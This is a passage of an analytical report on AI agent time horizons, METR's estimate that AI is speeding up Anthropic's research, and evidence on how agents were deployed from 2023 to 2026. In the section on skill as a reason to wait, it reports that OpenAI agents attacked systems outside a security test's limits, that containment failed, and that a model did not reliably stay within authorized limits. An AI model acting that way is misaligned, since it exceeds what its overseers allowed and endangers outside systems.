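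The 80% horizons are fragile because they are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. If agents had succeeded 32% of the time on the longer tasks in October, instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The 50% estimate for October is much more reliable because agents succeeded almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

### Naam's case against the graphs

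The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The similar chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model covers only one period, so it cannot show growth.

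Naam compares these figures with a prediction of what METR's tests would show, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five-point increase in ECI. If current models follow that trend, their 80% horizons on METR's tests would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For OpenAI, the predicted horizon is nearly nine hours, compared with the internal figure of 16 minutes.

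He also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, and much more slowly than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI capabilities take off rapidly. He thinks forecasters reasonably relied on benchmarks when they had nothing better, but should now give more weight to data from actual use.

Part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own experts would need, this could account for as much as a factor of ten, leaving gaps of about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. Naam treats this as too small to explain the gap, but it could account for most of it if experts really are ten times as fast.

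METR also concedes much of Naam's point about levels in its published explanations. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and that most jobs are messier than its tests. His evidence weakens forecasts of automation based on METR's graph more than it weakens the graph itself.

His argument about growth is harder to assess. Researchers choose which assignments to give agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Success would then rise slowly even if the agents were improving quickly. A fixed set of tests avoids this problem. The result also depends on the reliability he chose. OpenAI's figures suggest little growth at 80% reliability but a doubling about every five months at 50%.

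Researchers who check the output anyway can benefit from the growth in time horizons at a 50% success rate, while a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs the higher success rate. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect unsupervised work to lag far behind the headline horizons, but it doesn't show that practical skill has stalled.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

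From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied what agents were contributing to research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens but didn't pay METR.

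METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

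This estimate depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The data also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the newer internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that people who look only at public models could miss the change. That might explain why METR's November update, which tested public models, found no similar jump in time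 horizons.

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been progressing at about 1.2 times its former rate.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its strongest internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Branwen's argument about slow steps applies here too. If AI makes half of the work 12 times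 as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the work as a whole is only about 1.8 times as fast.

AI can evidently speed up research a good deal before it can do the research alone. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, and METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Similarly, in OpenAI's data, agents often needed a person to step in on tasks of a few hours.

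METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it has little confidence in this finding. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

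### More AI or more money?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. In Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the strongest competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but Anthropic could also have hired more people, bought better data or built more training environments. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to ordinary progress look like an acceleration. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

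The two explanations also overlap. When a company spends more to run AI agents for its researchers, an economist can count the money as an input while METR counts the result as a contribution from AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to estimate how fast the models would have improved if Anthropic had spent the same amount on people, experiments and data instead.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

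Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was difficult to know exactly how much AI was helping. He said Anthropic withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

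## 2023 to 2026: what was deployed, and whether skill explains it

Between 2022 and 2026, agentic systems went from demonstrations to products that earn billions of dollars a quarter. There is now enough evidence to test three readings of Chan and colleagues' claim: that organizations won't deploy agentic systems that lack practical skill, that they will deploy any that have it, and that skill determines how fast deployment grows.

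### Products that came too early

In September 2022, the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that carried out written requests in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. A user could ask it to find a house within a budget or update a record in a company's sales software. Investors put $350 million into Adept in March 2023, but ACT-1 never became a widely available product. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and many of his colleagues, and licensed the company's technology.

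Two consumer devices got further. Humane began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The pin was a small wearable computer with a camera, microphone and projector that Humane hoped would replace many uses of a phone. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. In August 2024, The Verge reported that customers were returning more pins than they were buying. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month.

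Rabbit sold about 100,000 of its $199 R1 devices on the promise of a "large action model" that would operate apps for the user. At launch, the R1 worked with only four outside services. The company's founder said in September 2024 that about 5,000 people were using it on a given day, or one in 20 buyers.

People evidently bought these products before the skills existed, so a convincing promise was enough to sell them, but not to keep people using them. If deployment means lasting use, the devices support the view that skill is necessary, though they also had other problems. The pin was expensive and overheated, and most buyers already owned a phone that did the same things better.

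### Why programmers adopted agents first

Coding agents followed a different course. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which plans, writes and tests code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May. Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. In February, OpenAI reported that over a million developers had used Codex in the past month, and that usage had doubled since it released a stronger coding model in mid-December.

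The timing of Codex's growth fits the idea that skill determines how quickly agents are adopted, but one doubling after one release could have other causes, such as advertising. People have also continued to use coding agents more. In a report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

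Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits Anthropic's early decision to train its models for coding with drawing in business customers. But skill at coding can't be the whole explanation, because code is also often cheap to check. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost of an acceptable result is

cost = (a + v) / p

This assumes that checking catches every failure and that the agent can simply try again. In the made-up example below, the agent is equally skilled at both jobs:

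| | Code with good tests | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one attempt | $5 | $5 |
| Cost of checking it | $15 | $120 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Average cost of an acceptable result | $40 | $250 |
| Cost of having a person do it | $200 | $200 |

A company would use the agent for the code but not for the memo. The agent would save money on the memo only if it succeeded more than 62.5% of the time. Programmers also already had the tools to undo most mistakes by going back to an earlier version of the code.

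### What customers paid

The best public evidence on spending comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* gives the annual and half-year figures. An amended filing added the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The split between the first two quarters in this table is approximate:

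| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

SiliconANGLE (2026) named Claude Code as one of the main contributors to this growth. The totals also include chatbot subscriptions and spending by companies that build their own products on Claude, so they overstate spending on agents.

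Existing Claude customers greatly increased their spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* cites a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. This means that for every $100 a group of customers spent the year before, the same group now spent about $900, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in 12 months.

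Most buyers of the R1 stopped using it, while Anthropic's customers increased their spending ninefold. That increase is good evidence that many organizations found the systems useful after trying them, but weaker evidence that they were right, since a company can spend more on a tool for a year without knowing whether it is worth the money.

Spending outside programming was much lower. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and claims that people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Yet business users who didn't write code spent less than $75 a month on average, which suggests that people can adopt an agent quickly and still use it little.

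### Anthropic as its own customer

Anthropic uses Claude more intensively than most of its customers do. In September 2026, more than 90% of contributions to its code came from Claude. Its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of that year as in 2024.

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt these numbers. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes. It also doesn't disclose how much of the code is used without human editing. The data comes from internal systems that no outsider has verified, and the claim also serves as advertising for Claude Code.

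Even if the numbers are right, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, far less than 45 times. Some of the extra code may have been for experiments that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to run.

Price also helps explain the heavy use. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April 2026, Anthropic's use of Claude would have cost more at customer prices than its staff did, excluding their pay in shares. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Models improved during those months, but probably by far less. Anthropic pays only the cost of the computing, so it can afford uses that would be too expensive for a customer.

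### How much freedom users give agents

A company can buy an agent and still approve everything it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much people let agents work alone. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented people from reading it.

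The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday, perhaps to more limited tasks.

Anthropic noticed that this growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. If skill alone determined how long people let an agent run, each release should have produced a jump. The researchers suggest that users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work, while the software around the model was improving. They conclude there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

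The smooth curve is some evidence against an important role for skill, but it doesn't rule one out. Users don't all switch to a new model on the same day, and the chart averages over seven days, so even a large improvement could look gradual. The length of a stretch also depends on speed, so a slow agent can lengthen it and a better model can shorten it by finishing sooner.

Experience with the tool made a clear difference:

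| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users stopped checking each action in advance and intervened more often when something went wrong. This looks like the change Google made to its data-centre cooling, where operators stopped approving every adjustment but could still take over. It also fits Branwen's argument that approving each step becomes too slow. But people who distrusted Claude may have quit before they became experienced, which could explain part of the difference.

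In the second data set, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Most agents in early 2026 were therefore still working under supervision and taking actions that could be undone. The companies that built them may also have had people review the results later, which Anthropic's data wouldn't show.

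Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. That figure overstates programming's share of deployments, because coding tasks need so many actions. If a coding task took 60 calls and every other task took four, coding would make up half of the calls with only about 6% of the tasks.

### Slow adoption across the economy

If skill drives deployment, broad surveys should show use accelerating as models improve. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share that had done so rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is an increase of about a fifth, over a period in which METR's latest trend would make time horizons almost five times as long.

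The comparison is less damaging than it looks. The Census question covers any use of AI, so a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a company that runs thousands of agents. Small businesses dominate the count because there are so many of them. If an existing user increases its spending ninefold, as Anthropic's customers did, the result does not change. The survey shows that AI was spreading slowly to new businesses, but it provides very little information about how much work agents were doing.

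McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which surveyed people about their own companies, covers agents more directly. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were expanding agent use beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from the year before.

So large companies were deploying more agents without more of them seeing a profit from AI. Perhaps the benefits take longer than a year to appear, or competition passes them on to customers through lower prices. Companies may also have deployed agents because it was fashionable. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and respondents may have little idea how much AI contributed to their companies' profits.

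### Experienced developers, timed

Productivity experiments avoid some of the problems with surveys, because people are bad at judging whether AI saves them time. METR demonstrated this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they used it, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

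Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had done so by 20%. More than two-thirds kept using Cursor after the study ended.

This is some of the best evidence that people adopt AI tools for reasons other than measured performance. The developers may have believed they were faster, or they may have found the work less tiring, which would also be a benefit. But the 16 developers knew their projects unusually well, so they weren't typical programmers, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

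METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new participants, though both estimates were compatible with no effect.

By then, the experiment was becoming less reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI half the time, and 30% to 50% of participants had held back tasks that they wanted AI for. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so METR thought the true benefit was likely larger than measured and announced that it would change the design. Programmers' reluctance to give up the tools suggests they valued them highly, but it also makes the benefit harder to measure.

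### More code than software

An individual can finish a task faster without the whole project benefiting. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. Adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the difference disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The researchers think the added complexity helped slow development to its earlier speed, because more complex code takes longer to change.

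According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases increased by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Steps that didn't get faster could explain much of that gap. If writing code makes up 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the team can release 1.3 times as much software, which matches the 30%. The remaining work might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and talking to users. Downloads are also limited by the time people have to try new software, which doesn't increase when developers produce more of it.

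These results make the amount of code that agents write weaker evidence of the value of deploying them, but they don't show that coding agents lack skill. Even so, a company could reasonably keep paying for a tool that lets it release 30% more software if the price is low enough.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests whether agents can do paid work from start to finish. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

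The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Many attempts produced damaged files, left out parts of the project or looked unprofessional.

These scores are far lower than METR's tests would suggest. METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.5, extended to 11.5-hour tasks, gives a success rate of 38%, ten times the model's rate on the freelance projects. METR mostly tests software work that a program can score, while many of the freelance projects depend on visual quality and specialized files.

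Agents at that time couldn't do most of the work in design or architecture, so low adoption in those fields is no evidence that companies were ignoring useful systems. The scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.5.

### When skill is a reason to wait

Skill is not sufficient for deployment, and can be a reason to restrict it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. The model was so good at finding such weaknesses that Anthropic feared what attackers could do with it.

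This counts only partly against the simplest version of the sufficiency claim. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but the selected organizations did use it, and they used it because of the same skill.

OpenAI went further in 2026. In August, after agents had attacked systems outside the limits of a security test, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after another containment failure, it said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

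Whether GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample depends on what counts as practical skill. If skill means the ability to complete difficult tasks, OpenAI held back a highly skilled system, so skill wasn't sufficient for deployment. If skill also includes keeping to the limits that users set, the model lacked part of it, and the case supports the view that skill is necessary for deployment. An employer would normally consider keeping to those limits part of doing a job well. But an agent can get better at completing tasks without getting better at respecting limits, so the two are worth measuring separately.

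Despite the pauses, agents inside OpenAI were still completing research assignments in October. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also hesitated, disclosing in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, even as it raced to meet demand for Claude.

Public embarrassment, fear of regulation and the risk of lawsuits could all have contributed to such decisions, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The delays were also short compared with the three years in which these products spread. They show that developers can choose to wait, but it's unclear whether developers would wait long if a rival went ahead.

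### Skill or price?

A customer can benefit as much from a cheaper agent as from a better one. If an attempt costs $6 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs $20 on average, leaving aside the cost of checking. Either doubling the success rate or halving the price lowers this to $10.

New models often change skill and price at once. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which would let a customer buy two-thirds more work for the same money. If usage then rises, it isn't clear whether skill or price caused the increase. To tell, researchers would need cases where only one changed, such as a price cut on an existing model.

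Customers care about price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The head of another company warns that businesses may switch to cheaper models, some of which he considers just as good. A company that switches still uses AI, so switching threatens Anthropic's revenue more than deployment.

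Investors paid for some of the early growth. In 2025, Anthropic's operating costs were about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue, or $2.43 without a large legal settlement. In the first half of 2026, they were $1.04. These costs include research and training as well as serving customers, so the shortfall doesn't directly measure a discount to customers. But revenue covered nearly all of these costs by 2026, so it is hard to attribute the continued growth mainly to investor subsidies.

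### Competition and liability

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to rivals' progress and to complaints about several of Anthropic's models. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer.

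Anthropic's models were still improving over that period. If he is right, a company's sales depend on how good its models are compared with its rivals', so a model can lose customers while getting better. A single company's revenue is therefore an unreliable measure of how skill affects deployment overall. Customers who move from Claude to Codex slow Anthropic's growth but leave the total number of agents in use about the same.

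Businesses may also adopt agents before they know whether the agents help, because they fear falling behind competitors. McKinsey's respondents reported more agents but no wider effect on profits, which would fit that pattern. But none of these surveys directly measured fear of competitors.

Liability, by contrast, can discourage companies from deploying agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who was denied a cheaper bereavement fare because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. A company whose agent signs contracts or moves money could face much larger claims.

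That might be one reason so few of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. But people would be just as cautious with unreliable agents even if nobody could sue. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers could compare the use of equally reliable agents in places with different liability rules, but the studies here don't do this.

### Hype and advance payment

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the range it had announced. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors bought despite widespread worry about an AI bubble. Their enthusiasm reflects what they expected from future deployment, so it isn't evidence of what agents could already do.

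But investment can affect deployment by paying for computing capacity before customers need it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the money also goes back to investors. Amazon, for instance, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services.

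Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the original prospectus. It has to pay for that capacity whether or not anyone uses it. If demand falls short of the forecasts, Anthropic will have a strong reason to sell the spare capacity cheaply, and companies might then deploy many more agents even if the agents are no more capable.
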